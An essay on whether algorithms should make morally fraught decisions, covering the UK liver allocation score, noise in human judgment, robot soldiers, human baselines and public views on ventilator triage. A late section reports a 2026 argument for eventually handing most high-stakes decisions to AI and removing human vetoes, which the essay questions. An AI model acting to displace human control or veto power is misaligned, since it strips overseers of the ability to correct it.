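# Should Algorithms Make Moral Decisions? Human Baselines, Correctness and Social Acceptability

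## What it means to let a machine make a moral choice

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and armies use computer systems to help decide what happens to particular people, such as who waits for trial in jail, who receives an organ and whose benefits stop. An algorithmic decision-maker is a system whose output settles, or largely settles, a question of this kind. Some are simple points formulas. Others are language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and give reasons in ordinary language. Many of these decisions are morally fraught, meaning that they trade off people's serious interests or rights and that thoughtful people disagree about them. Critics doubt that a machine should make such choices at all. Defenders often answer that it only needs to be better than the people who would otherwise decide.

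The sharing out of donated livers in the United Kingdom is a useful example. Since March 2018 a computer has ranked most of the adults on the national waiting list whenever a liver becomes available from a donor who has suffered brain death. The patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score gets the offer. Under NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, the score draws on 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood chemistry, and 6 about the donor. It is a subtraction:

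*benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant*

NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper of November 2021, specifies that both terms in the score, expected survival with and without a transplant, cover only five years. In an invented example, a woman of 62 can expect to live 300 days of the next five years without a transplant and 1,600 with one, so her score is 1,300. A man of 30 can expect 900 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, so his score is 700 and the woman gets the liver. If the score covered a whole lifetime, the man would probably come first, because he might gain several decades.

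### Where the value judgments enter

The most important value judgment is the choice of goal. According to NHSBT, a working group set out in 2013 to find the method that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations objected that the scheme leaves out quality of life, and they included testimony from people who had waited for years, too ill to work.

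Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the five-year limit to a practical constraint: the developers had only five years of follow-up data readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015 that the limit would understate how much younger patients would benefit. The NHS has replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score over three financial years. This disproves the strongest complaint, that no young adult can reach the top of the ranking, but the limit may still rank them too low. A review of the scheme had finished by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that it would move to implementation.

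The way designers measure a goal can affect who benefits. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes a 2008 American proposal to maximise the years of life that recipients gain from a kidney, which would have put younger people first. The British liver score has nearly the same stated aim but tends to favour older people.

Ranking patients by the survival they would gain is a consequentialist rule. Consequentialist ethics judges a choice only by its outcomes, and utilitarianism, its best-known form, adds up everyone's welfare. Deontological ethics holds that duties and rights also count and that good outcomes do not override them. On this view, a hospital may owe something to the patient who has waited longest, even if another would gain more days of life, and it must never kill one patient to save five others with his organs.

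Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realism is right, a computer and a committee could both give a liver to the wrong patient even if everyone approved. If it is wrong, "the right patient" has to mean the right one according to some set of rules or values that people hold.

People make further judgments when they choose settings that look technical. Statisticians fitted the weights in the liver score to records of past patients, so that each fact counts to the extent that it predicts death. But in May 2023, according to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the scheme's managers set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero after a committee discussion, although the factor was statistically significant.

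The choice of training examples matters as much. The developers trained the first version on patients who registered between 2006 and 2012, using separate models for people with and without cancer. It predicted that, other things being equal, patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than those without. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, the score rarely allocated livers to cancer patients for about three years, and the developers revised it in 2022.

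The rules also include cut-offs, such as allowing only patients within 20 kilograms of the donor's weight into the ranking. Patients with "variant syndromes", a group that includes people listed because of unbearable itching, have a separate list with the longest wait first, and a random draw sends one liver in ten to it. NHSBT based that fraction on the group's share of new registrations, but another committee could have defended one in five.

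Having to write all this down has a benefit, because it forces policymakers to commit to particular principles. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues point out that doctors who ration intensive-care beds often follow principles that vary from doctor to doctor and that they may not be aware of. Narayanan and colleagues accept this benefit but see a drawback. They argue that automation tilts policy towards utilitarianism, though nobody voted for this, because survival is easy to calculate, unlike what people deserve.

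### How much people hand over

A system may advise, decide unless a person intervenes, or decide alone. Philosophy Talk's *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2018), an episode of an American radio programme, gives an example of advice. At a bail hearing in San Francisco, a risk tool recommended the release of a man charged with carrying a loaded gun. The judge disagreed "very strongly" and set bail at $150,000. The decision was formally his alone, but the line between advising and deciding is less clear in practice, because a judge with too many cases may simply follow the tool. People can also influence the tool. The sociologist Angèle Christin, the programme's guest, reported that some of the court staff who type in a defendant's details know how to alter them to get the result they want.

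The liver scheme chooses the recipient unless a person intervenes, and the power to intervene is narrow. A surgeon may refuse a liver for the patient the computer selected but may not give it to someone else on the ward. Surgeons often refuse the liver or find it unusable. Of the 4,419 livers that went to the score-ranked list between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding the first wave of COVID-19, named patients on that list received 2,389, according to NHSBT.

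In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines an accident directly in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside. It has to decide alone, because handing control to a passenger who has not been watching the road would do little good.

### Formulas, trained systems and language models

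How well anyone can check a decision depends on the type of system. A points formula has a few inputs and fixed weights. Britain's older measure of liver disease severity, which uses blood levels of a few markers, comes close to this. Anyone with the formula can work out a score by hand and see which input raised or lowered it. Seeing how the formula affects whole groups of people is harder and requires data.

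A system trained on past cases gets its weights from an automatic search for the best fit. The liver score is a simple example, using regression models whose coefficients a statistician can read. Its error about cancer still went unnoticed for years, probably because it arose from the combination of two sets of models that each looked reasonable. Researchers could find it only by running simulated patients through both. A large neural network, the usual product of modern machine learning, is much harder to read because its many internal weights have no labels.

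Outsiders can still test such systems without reading them. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. A surgeon and his team had built a web calculator, and she learned from it how the liver score treated her age. They add that people looking for unfairness tend to check the list of inputs, but the predicted outcome, here survival to five years, often matters more.

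UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a study in the same field, in which researchers at a Toronto hospital network simulated a transplant selection committee with several language-model "agents", each with a specialised task. A tester can easily ask a language model to explain its verdict in plain English, then change one detail of the case and ask again. But the explanation is also generated text. It may not describe the computation that produced the verdict, and there is no list of weights to check it against.

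### Judges, programs and prejudice

Philosophy Talk's *Should Algorithms Decide?*, an essay accompanying the radio episode, begins by conceding that no step-by-step procedure computes the value of a human life. Programmers can nevertheless assign weights to age, income or health and use the resulting number to decide who receives treatment. People already trust computers with their lives in air traffic control, but there everyone agrees that the aim is to keep the planes apart.

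On sentencing, the essayist grants that judges have empathy and a sense of duty that computers lack. Judges may also have racial biases, political agendas and strong emotional reactions, whereas a program could apply the sentencing guidelines impartially. But biased people write the programs, often unaware of their bias. The reply is that engineers can test and correct a program, while nobody can rewrite a judge's brain. The essayist thinks this reply worked for older software, in which people wrote every rule, but fails for machine learning, because the training data may reflect a history of discrimination and the finished network may be too opaque to repair. The essay ends with a call to slow down.

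The last step goes too far. Engineers can retrain an opaque network, and auditors can test it on thousands of invented defendants, which no one can do with a judge. The contrast between empathy and prejudice is also less clear than it seems, because both depend on the judge's freedom to respond to the individual defendant, and a rule that removes that freedom reduces both.

Christin says in Philosophy Talk's episode that an algorithm needs a clear goal, while bail has several: public safety, equal treatment of similar defendants, and a chance of rehabilitation. The essay misses this point. She considers medicine easier because everybody wants patients to be healthy. That is true of diagnosis, but not of deciding which of two patients should get a liver they both need.

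### Why people automate moral decisions

Conitzer notes that programmers can build on precise frameworks for logic, probability and game theory, but that no such framework for moral reasoning is widely accepted. He lists seven overlapping reasons why people may automate moral decisions anyway, but does not claim that the benefits outweigh the harms in any of his examples. The risk he attaches to each depends mostly on whether a person can review the decision.

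Speed is the clearest danger. In the car or in cyberwarfare, nobody can check the choice before it takes effect, so he sees no built-in limit on how bad the consequences can be. Better world models are the next clearest danger. An AI system may predict a drug's effects better than doctors can but be unable to explain why in words, and people cannot properly review a proposal whose grounds they do not understand. Cases where people judge poorly because they are drunk, exhausted or personally involved are more mixed. His example is a program that holds back a late-night email until morning, although the message might be a sound warning to a friend about the man she is with. A second person could quickly check the decision to hold the email, but other cases allow no time for that.

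In his account, using algorithms for reasons of scale or cost carries less risk. No staff could decide for each user whether to show a sensitive advertisement, but reviewers can check a sample of the decisions, and check more often where more is at stake. The same remedy applies to a government health line that uses AI to save money and must choose which callers reach one of the few human advisers. Sampling catches patterns of error, but it does little for a caller who has already received a wrong answer.

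In complex optimization, the moral question is part of a hard calculation. In a kidney exchange, for example, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Finding the largest possible number of transplants is difficult for a computer, and Awad and colleagues observe that several solutions may reach the same maximum while saving different people. A committee could choose from a shortlist, but the computer would already have made much of the choice by drawing up that shortlist from a vast number of options. Conitzer thinks review can limit this risk, since people can compare the computer's plan with one of their own.

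His remaining reason, transparency of process, is hard to reconcile with human review. A system fixed in advance can't be bribed, and auditors can test it for bias. Letting officials overrule it whenever they like would remove much of that benefit, but never letting them overrule it would leave its mistakes uncorrected. He suggests letting a supermajority of human judges overrule it.

### The form of the claim

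Speed, scale and cost explain why an organisation might automate a decision that an attentive person would make better. In the health-line example, the organisation accepts worse service for callers to save money. The other four reasons rest on a claim that the system improves on human judgment in some way, and nobody can test that claim until it is put in the form "system A does better than humans H on decisions D by standard S".

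For livers, A is the benefit score, in either its 2018 or its 2022 version. H is the previous arrangement. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) reports that livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and within each centre by estimated need. H is therefore already a mixture of doctors, rules and formulas, and a different choice of H could change the verdict. D covers offers to adults on the ordinary waiting list after a donor's brain death. It excludes the decision to put someone on the list, as well as livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which are still assigned by the centres.

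The choice of the standard S makes the most difference. One candidate is the share of patients who die, or become too ill for a transplant, within a year of joining the list. NHSBT puts this at 10 to 11 percent before the scheme and between 6 and 12 percent in the periods since, so it improved in some periods but not in others. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the score has saved lives but suspect that part of the gain came from replacing regional lists with a national one, which needed no new score. S could also be years of life over a whole lifetime, or quality of life while waiting. Or it might be what patients could reasonably accept, which may differ from what any theory calls correct.

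## The argument that a machine need only do better than people usually do

Showing that a system beats people by some standard does not yet show that anyone should use it. Defenders of automation usually get from the first claim to the second with a short argument:

1. Someone has to make the decision.
2. The people who make it now often decide badly and inconsistently.
3. The system would decide better.
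4. So refusing to use the system causes wrongs that its use would have prevented.

The argument is attractive because a system can make many mistakes and still pass, while anyone who wants to keep human officials has to answer for those officials' mistakes. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), notes that some people wonder whether human fallibility creates a duty to hand certain decisions over to machines. She thinks it does not, partly for reasons of dignity that would apply even if the system were always right. But the argument also has problems even if all that matters is whether the machine does better than people.

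### Whether anyone has to decide

The first premise is true of donated livers, because every usable liver has to go to someone. It is less certain elsewhere. A government that struggles to judge benefit claims accurately could simplify the rules, or pay first and check later, and a soldier or a weapon can hold fire.

How quickly someone has to decide also matters. Susienka points out that judges and doctors usually have more time than a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon. The need to decide a court case does not justify deciding it in a second.

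Automation can also increase the number of decisions. Suppose an office reviews 1,000 people's benefits once a year and gets 10 percent wrong, which makes 100 mistakes. It then buys a system that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, and because each review now costs almost nothing, it reviews everyone monthly. The system makes 600 mistakes a year. The system is more accurate per decision, but people are worse off unless the extra reviews do enough good to make up for the extra mistakes.

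### How badly people decide

There is good evidence for the second premise, and much of it concerns noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. In a talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein presented his research on noise with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, who studies business decisions. He used bathroom scales to explain the difference between noise and bias. His own scale is biased because it always shows six pounds too many. A noisy scale shows slightly too much one day and slightly too little the next.

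The project began at an insurance company, where Kahneman asked underwriters, the employees who set the price of a policy, to price a set of cases. According to *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, the company's executives expected two underwriters looking at the same case to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent of the pair's average, so if one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700.

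Sunstein argues that the harm from such errors usually adds up, although people tend to assume that the errors cancel out. An insurer loses customers when it charges too much and money when it charges too little. Likewise, a benefit wrongly paid to one person does nothing for another who was wrongly refused.

Sunstein describes several sources of noise. The same judge may be more lenient the day after his football team wins. One judge may be harsher than another overall, and two people may agree about a case but use a rating scale differently. He reports that the largest source is what he calls pattern noise, where each person has their own mix of strictness and leniency, so that one judge is hard on car thieves and easy on financial criminals while another is the reverse. This is difficult to correct because a manager can't simply tell one of them to be tougher.

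Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, which is useful for morally difficult choices. If two officials reach opposite verdicts on the same claim under the same rule, at least one has misapplied it. Where thoughtful people disagree about the rule itself, both verdicts may be defensible, but the outcome still depends on luck. A member of a university admissions committee told Sunstein that the committee's decisions depended on who happened to read the file.

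Removing noise does not guarantee better decisions, though. A standard result in statistics splits the error into two parts:

*average squared error = bias² + noise²*

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the decisions spread around their average. Suppose the correct sentence for a crime is 24 months, and three judges would give 12, 24 and 36. Their bias is zero, and their noise² is 96. A program that gives everyone 36 months has no noise, but its bias² is 144, so it does worse than the judges. A program that gives everyone 30 months has a bias² of 36, so it does better. This calculation depends on knowing the correct sentence, which people often disagree about.

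Sunstein holds that algorithms eliminate noise by definition. This is true of a fixed formula with the same inputs, but people often supply the inputs. His own example, the Apgar score, relies on medical staff to rate a newborn's colour, pulse and other signs, and he says only that it brings noise close to zero. A language model can add noise because it usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently when asked again. If neighbouring offices buy different systems, similar claimants can still get different results.

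The third premise needs evidence about the particular system. Sunstein cites studies of bail in which an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people. Results like this depend on what the designers count as success. In Susienka's example, a bank uses AI to judge who is creditworthy. The bank may care mainly about avoiding bad loans, and so accept a system that is better for the bank but probably not for the applicants, because it also turns away many people who would have repaid.

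### Arkin on soldiers and the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, applies the comparative argument to killing in war. He points out that civilians die because of soldiers' carelessness, anger and frustration, and cites a 2006 report by the US Army's surgeon general on troops in Iraq as evidence that respect for civilian life was lagging. He doubts that many soldiers can strictly follow the laws of war in modern combat, under conditions no human being was designed for.

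One of his main reasons for thinking that robots could do better is that they do not need to protect themselves. When a car fails to stop at a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is an attacker or just confused may die, so he may shoot too early. A robot could wait, because only a machine would be lost. It also would not be angry about a friend who died the day before.

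In IEEE Spectrum, Arkin concludes that if robots can follow the laws of war better than people, there may even be a "moral imperative" to use them. He says this is not a short-term goal, so his third premise is a prediction. He defends it by comparing sceptics to people who might once have ruled out supersonic aircraft or space stations. The comparison is limited because engineers could all agree on whether an aircraft had passed the speed of sound, while it is much harder to agree on whether a robot has correctly judged that an attack would kill too many civilians for its military purpose.

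Arkin compares robots with soldiers who are in danger. But a soldier who controls an armed vehicle from a distant base is also out of danger and can wait before firing. So part of the benefit Arkin expects comes from moving the soldier out of danger, which does not require the machine to decide. A self-directed robot might still be faster than a remote operator and less prone to anger. But if robots made it easier to use force, commanders might use it more often, and more civilians could die even if each attack were more careful. A better record would also not settle who is responsible when a robot kills someone unlawfully.

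### How the baseline changes the verdict

The human baseline is the set of human decisions against which a system is compared. The choice of baseline can change how well the system compares, as an invented example shows. A benefits office receives 1,000 claims that it ought to pay. Its officials wrongly refuse 100, scattered at random among the claimants. Appeals correct half of these mistakes, which leaves 50 people without money that the office owes them.

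A system decides the same claims. It wrongly refuses 60, all from one group of 120 claimants, and appeals correct none of these errors. Perhaps these claimants have irregular earnings, the system overestimates their income, and the appeal panel relies on the same income figure.

The system makes fewer mistakes than officials on first decisions, 60 compared with 100, but more once appeals are counted, 60 compared with 50. All of its mistakes affect one group, whose members have a 50 percent risk of a wrong decision at both stages, while the other 880 claimants have no risk. When officials decide, everyone has the same risk, 10 percent at first and 5 percent after appeals. Compared with officials and appeals together, the system prevents 44 lasting mistakes outside the group and adds 54 inside it.

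Someone who only counts mistakes will see a difference of 10, but people in the group will care that they are now ten times as likely to lose their money. Better appeals would help but might not be enough. If appeals corrected 20 of the system's mistakes, the system would have the lower total, 40 against 50, but a third of the group would still be without their money.

The office could also improve its officials. Suppose that training would reduce their wrongful refusals from 100 to 70, and that the best official would wrongly refuse only 40 of the 1,000. If appeals again correct half of the mistakes, the figures are as follows:

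| Who decides | Wrongly refused at first | Still refused after appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Typical officials | 100 | 50 |
| Better-trained officials | 70 | 35 |
| The best official | 40 | 20 |
| The system | 60 | 60 |

The system does better than typical and better-trained officials on first decisions, but worse than the best official. After appeals, it does worse than all of them.

The right baseline is usually what would happen if the office did not use the system. That is rarely a decision by the best official, who cannot decide every claim. It can also be hard to tell who the best official is. If every official wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten on average, about 12 percent will by luck make no mistakes in their first 20 valid claims. The best official is more useful as evidence of what a person can achieve, and colleagues may be able to learn from that official's methods.

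Whether to count appeals depends on the decision. Nobody can take back a transplanted liver or a gunshot, so the first decision matters most in those cases. A benefits office can correct its mistakes, but a successful appeal may take months, and the claimant goes without the money in the meantime. The officials' record includes 50 people who get their money late as well as 50 who never get it. If a late payment is more than a fifth as bad as no payment, the officials do more total harm than the system, even after appeals. The system would still do most of its harm to one group.

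The example leaves out invalid claims. An office that approved every claim would never wrongly refuse anyone, so a full comparison also has to count payments to people who are not entitled to them.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that an algorithmic decision-maker repeats its mistakes at scale. Susienka raises it against biased systems, whose errors often follow old patterns of injustice. Someone refused by a human official can try again with another. If each official wrongly refuses one valid claim in ten at random, the chance of three wrongful refusals in a row is one in a thousand. But a system that gets someone's income wrong will probably do so every time, in every office that uses it.

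The usual reply is that a repeated mistake is easier to find and fix. A programmer may be able to correct all 60 wrongful refusals with one change, but no single change would correct 100 scattered human errors. The strength of this reply depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose the benefits office gets 1,000 valid claims every year, its officials would leave 50 people a year without their money, and a repair would remove all of the system's errors. If the office makes the repair after one year, the system will have wronged 60 people, a total the officials would pass early in the second year. If the repair takes three years, about as long as the liver score's error about cancer lasted, the system will have wronged 180 people, and the officials would not pass that total until the fourth year. Someone also has to look for mistakes group by group, because the overall error rate may look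 fine.

Another objection is that the argument ignores the option of helping people decide better. Susienka worries that handing decisions to AI means giving up on improving ourselves, and on our responsibility to try. The Apgar score, which Sunstein uses to support algorithms, supports her point because medical staff still make the assessment, without a computer. If a checklist removes most of the noise, a fair test should compare the new system with officials who use one.

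Defenders of automation can reply that training is slow and expensive, that staff leave, and that people suffer from bad decisions while waiting for improvements that may never come. This is a fair point against an office that promises reform and never pays for it. It is weaker when the office has money for a new system but has never considered spending that money on training, extra staff or a faster appeals process.

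Buyers and suppliers also have a reason to choose a weak baseline. An office that wants to save money can defend its purchase more easily if it compares the system with tired, badly trained officials and ignores appeals against their decisions. The comparison may also credit the system with the effects of other changes introduced alongside it, such as the liver scheme's switch to a national list.

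Buyers, however, have something to lose if a system fails in public, and critics can cheat too, by comparing the system with a wise and patient judge of a kind few defendants face. The office can partly guard against cheating by either side if it publishes its baseline and measure of success before anyone sees the results, and lets someone with no stake in the purchase run the test.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

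In 2026 writers and company leaders argued over a much broader version of this claim. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The research organisation Forethought published the essay as a guest post in June.

The essay's main reason is that future AI could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Its evidence for the second premise differs from Sunstein's. Past societies committed terrible wrongs that most of their members accepted, and the blogger thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. We may be making such a mistake about the suffering of wild animals, or may soon make one about conscious computer programs. In Sunstein's terms, this would be bias with little noise. Nearly everyone would be wrong in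 the same way, so comparing officials with one another would not reveal it.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most decisions to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, either from consistently good behaviour when they have the chance to misbehave or from research into their inner workings. They should be good at moral philosophy and willing to revise their values. They should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which the blogger thinks current systems lack. They should be vastly more intelligent than us. Finally, they should prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then go through a period in which people make the biggest decisions with their advice.

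These conditions rule out a handoff to today's systems, but some of them would be hard to check. The blogger suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, and wants the AI to hold some moral views that people do not. Philosophers disagree about many moral questions, so if an AI reached a surprising conclusion, they might not be able to tell whether it had found a moral truth or made a mistake.

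That leads to the worry that correct moral advice might look alien. An AI could conclude that the best future contains enormous numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living, which would horrify most of us. The blogger replies that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway unless we lock in our present ones, and that it would have been terrible if any past society had locked in its own. A future without a handoff may also go badly, and a handoff only has to be better than that. People could even make a deal to keep control of the solar system while AI directs the use of distant space.

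The blogger also argues that if there are moral truths we would care about after careful reflection, we already have reason to follow them. Similarly, if your drink is poisoned, you already have a reason not to drink it, even if you don't know about the poison, because you would refuse it if you did. If there are no such moral truths, the AI should look for a good compromise between the values people would hold after reflection.

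The poison example is less helpful than it seems. Someone who learns about the poison still wants to stay alive and has only learned how to do so. Following alien moral advice might require them to give up what they want. A moral realist may accept this, because realists think a person's deepest aims can be wrong. Non-realists have less reason to accept it, although the blogger's compromise is meant for them.

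The essay also considers an alternative baseline, in which people stay in charge and take advice from AI. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, and adds that people would probably ignore the advice that mattered most. Chess differs from moral decisions, though, in that everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A veto can also be worth having even if most uses of it are mistakes. Suppose that people block 100 of the AI's plans, 99 of which would each have done one unit of good and one of which would have done 1,000 units of harm. Together, the vetoes would have prevented a net 901 units of harm. The case for removing the veto therefore depends on both how often the AI is right and whether it could still make rare and disastrous errors.

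In November, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over the question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue by comparison that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that refusing to hand over other decisions could likewise become irrational or even unethical. Mills relied partly on unnamed sources, but also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would really want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided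 worse.

Executives at rival companies took the opposite view, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. A few days later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

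Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy, meaning the right to decide, for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that autocracy would be wrong even if an autocrat made decisions more efficiently. In his view, the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" and described his view of letting it complete tasks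 as mixed. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagreed about whether the reply was sincere. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that one could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit. All these companies sell AI, so their executives' statements about control are partly marketing.

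Some people who expect a handoff do not defend it as an improvement. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that a handoff is inevitable, whether or not people there think it is good. He urged his audience to reject that consensus, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that a handoff is not a good solution, but he considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

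Amodei's distinction between tasks and government limits the comparative argument. Doing better than people may be enough for a task, but he thinks that better decisions are not enough for government. Many of the decisions that public bodies already automate, however, are both tasks and acts of government. A program that assesses benefit claims completes a task for an office, and it also exercises the state's power over someone who may not be able to pay the rent.

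## Two standards of "better": correct in theory and acceptable to society

A program that assesses benefit claims can be better than the officials it replaces in one sense and worse in another. It may follow the rules more accurately although the rules are unjust, or reach fair results that claimants will not put up with. Someone who calls a machine's decision better than a person's may mean any of four things:

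1. The machine applied the stated rule correctly.
2. A moral theory endorses the result.
3. People in fact approve of the result, or at least tolerate it.
4. The people affected could reasonably be expected to accept the result, given good information and fair terms.

A decision is theoretically correct by a stated rule or moral theory if it follows from that rule or theory. Rules and theories can conflict, as when a judge departs from the law to avoid an injustice. Social acceptance means that people approve of or tolerate a decision, which researchers can measure with surveys. Social acceptability means that people could reasonably accept it. Surveys alone can't establish this, because people sometimes approve of or reject things for bad reasons.

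The distinction between acceptance and acceptability is familiar from debates about wind farms and nuclear power. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, defines social acceptance as a community's accepting or merely tolerating a new technology. He uses "ethical acceptability" for a judgment that involves reflecting on the moral issues the technology raises, considering both moral theory and what the people affected could accept. He draws on the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who warns against equating acceptance with acceptability. For van de Poel, acceptance takes people's judgments as given, while acceptability also requires examining whether those judgments are sound.

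Toleration is weak evidence of approval. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* points out that people may put up with a risk without endorsing it. Similarly, a claimant who never appeals may be satisfied with the decision or just too tired to fight it.

### One ventilator and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one available ventilator and two patients, Ann and Ben, who will both die without it. Each has a 60 percent chance of surviving with it. If they survived, Ann would live for another 50 years and Ben for another 20. Treating Ann adds 30 years of life on average (0.6 × 50), and treating Ben adds 12.

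The hospital could maximise life-years, hold a lottery, or treat whoever arrived first. The table compares these rules. Its last column gives average fairness ratings from 1,998 people in North America and Europe, on a scale from 1 (not fair at all) to 6 (very fair) (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025, *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*).

| Rule | Who gets the ventilator | Average years gained | Fairness rating |
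|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise life-years | Ann | 30 | 4.4 |
| Lottery | Ann or Ben, with equal chances | 21 | 2.4 |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrived first | 21, if arrival is unrelated to life expectancy | 3.3 |

The rating in the top row is for treating the patients with the most years left to live, which the survey called "youngest first".

Whether a program has applied a rule correctly depends on which factors the rule includes. British professional guidance in 2020 mentioned frailty, chance of survival and expected length of treatment. For extreme shortages, it added age and other illnesses as signs of whether a patient would survive. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) reports that the guidance did not include how long a patient would live afterwards. Ann and Ben could therefore be tied under the guidance, and a program that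 chose Ann for her extra 30 years would be adding a criterion.

Other written rules would rank one above the other. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) describes the Swiss rules for donor organs, which put the most urgent cases first, then those who would benefit most, and use waiting time only to break ties. If a hospital used these rules for ventilators and measured benefit in years of life, Ann would get the ventilator.

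Moral theories disagree too. A utilitarian would treat Ann, other things being equal, because she would gain more life. A strict egalitarian would draw lots. Prioritarians, who give priority to whoever is worst off, need to know more about the patients. If Ann is 30, Ben is 60 and both would live to 80 if treated, Ann has the stronger claim because she has had less life so far. But if both are 30 and Ben has a chronic illness that will kill him at 50, Ben is arguably worse off, though a utilitarian would still treat Ann.

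Under a single theory, the best rule can also change with conditions. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models a hospital that can give its ventilators first to the patients who would gain most or first to the worst off. In the model, for any given supply of ventilators, the hospital should start with the worst off if the share of vulnerable patients is below a threshold, and with those who would gain most if it is above. A program that always used the same rule would sometimes be wrong by the model's standard.

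### What people say they would choose

When surveys ask people to choose between two patients, most choose the one like Ann. Wilkinson and colleagues surveyed 763 people in the United Kingdom, selected to resemble the general population. When the patients' life expectancies differed by at least ten years, 78 to 83 percent chose the patient expected to live longer. When one patient was expected to live 15 years and the other 14, 55 percent preferred to toss a coin. In Keßler and Krumpal's experiment, respondents were 28 percentage points less likely to give the ventilator to a patient of 75 than to one of 25, while a patient's disability made almost no difference.

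Surveys about general rules show less agreement. *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022) polled representative samples in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States on five criteria, including age and the chance of recovery. Depending on the country, 23 to 35 percent of people rated none of the criteria above both a lottery and first come, first served. Another 12 to 23 percent rated all five above both. *Who Shall Not Be Treated* (2016) found that majorities in most of 28 nations rejected age as a criterion for treatment.

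The available options probably explain part of the difference. Wilkinson and colleagues' respondents could choose either patient or a coin toss, but they couldn't choose to treat whoever came first. Someone may also dislike a general policy of ranking patients but still prefer saving 50 years of life to saving 20 when forced to choose. A hospital that wants to know what the public thinks about Ann and Ben therefore has to decide which of these questions to ask.

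Support for first come, first served varies even among surveys about general rules. It scored between 50 and 66 out of 100 in the four countries Awad and colleagues surveyed. But Buckwalter and Peterson (2020), in *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that Americans disagreed with treating patients in order of arrival. In Krütli and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of Swiss lay people called waiting lists for organs fair. Some ethicists reject waiting lists because the lists favour well-off people and are open to corruption.

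Lotteries are unpopular almost everywhere. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names, and half that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most. Average agreement was 37 out of 100 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors. Yet in an influential *New England Journal of Medicine* article, experts had recommended lotteries over first come, first served for patients with similar prognoses.

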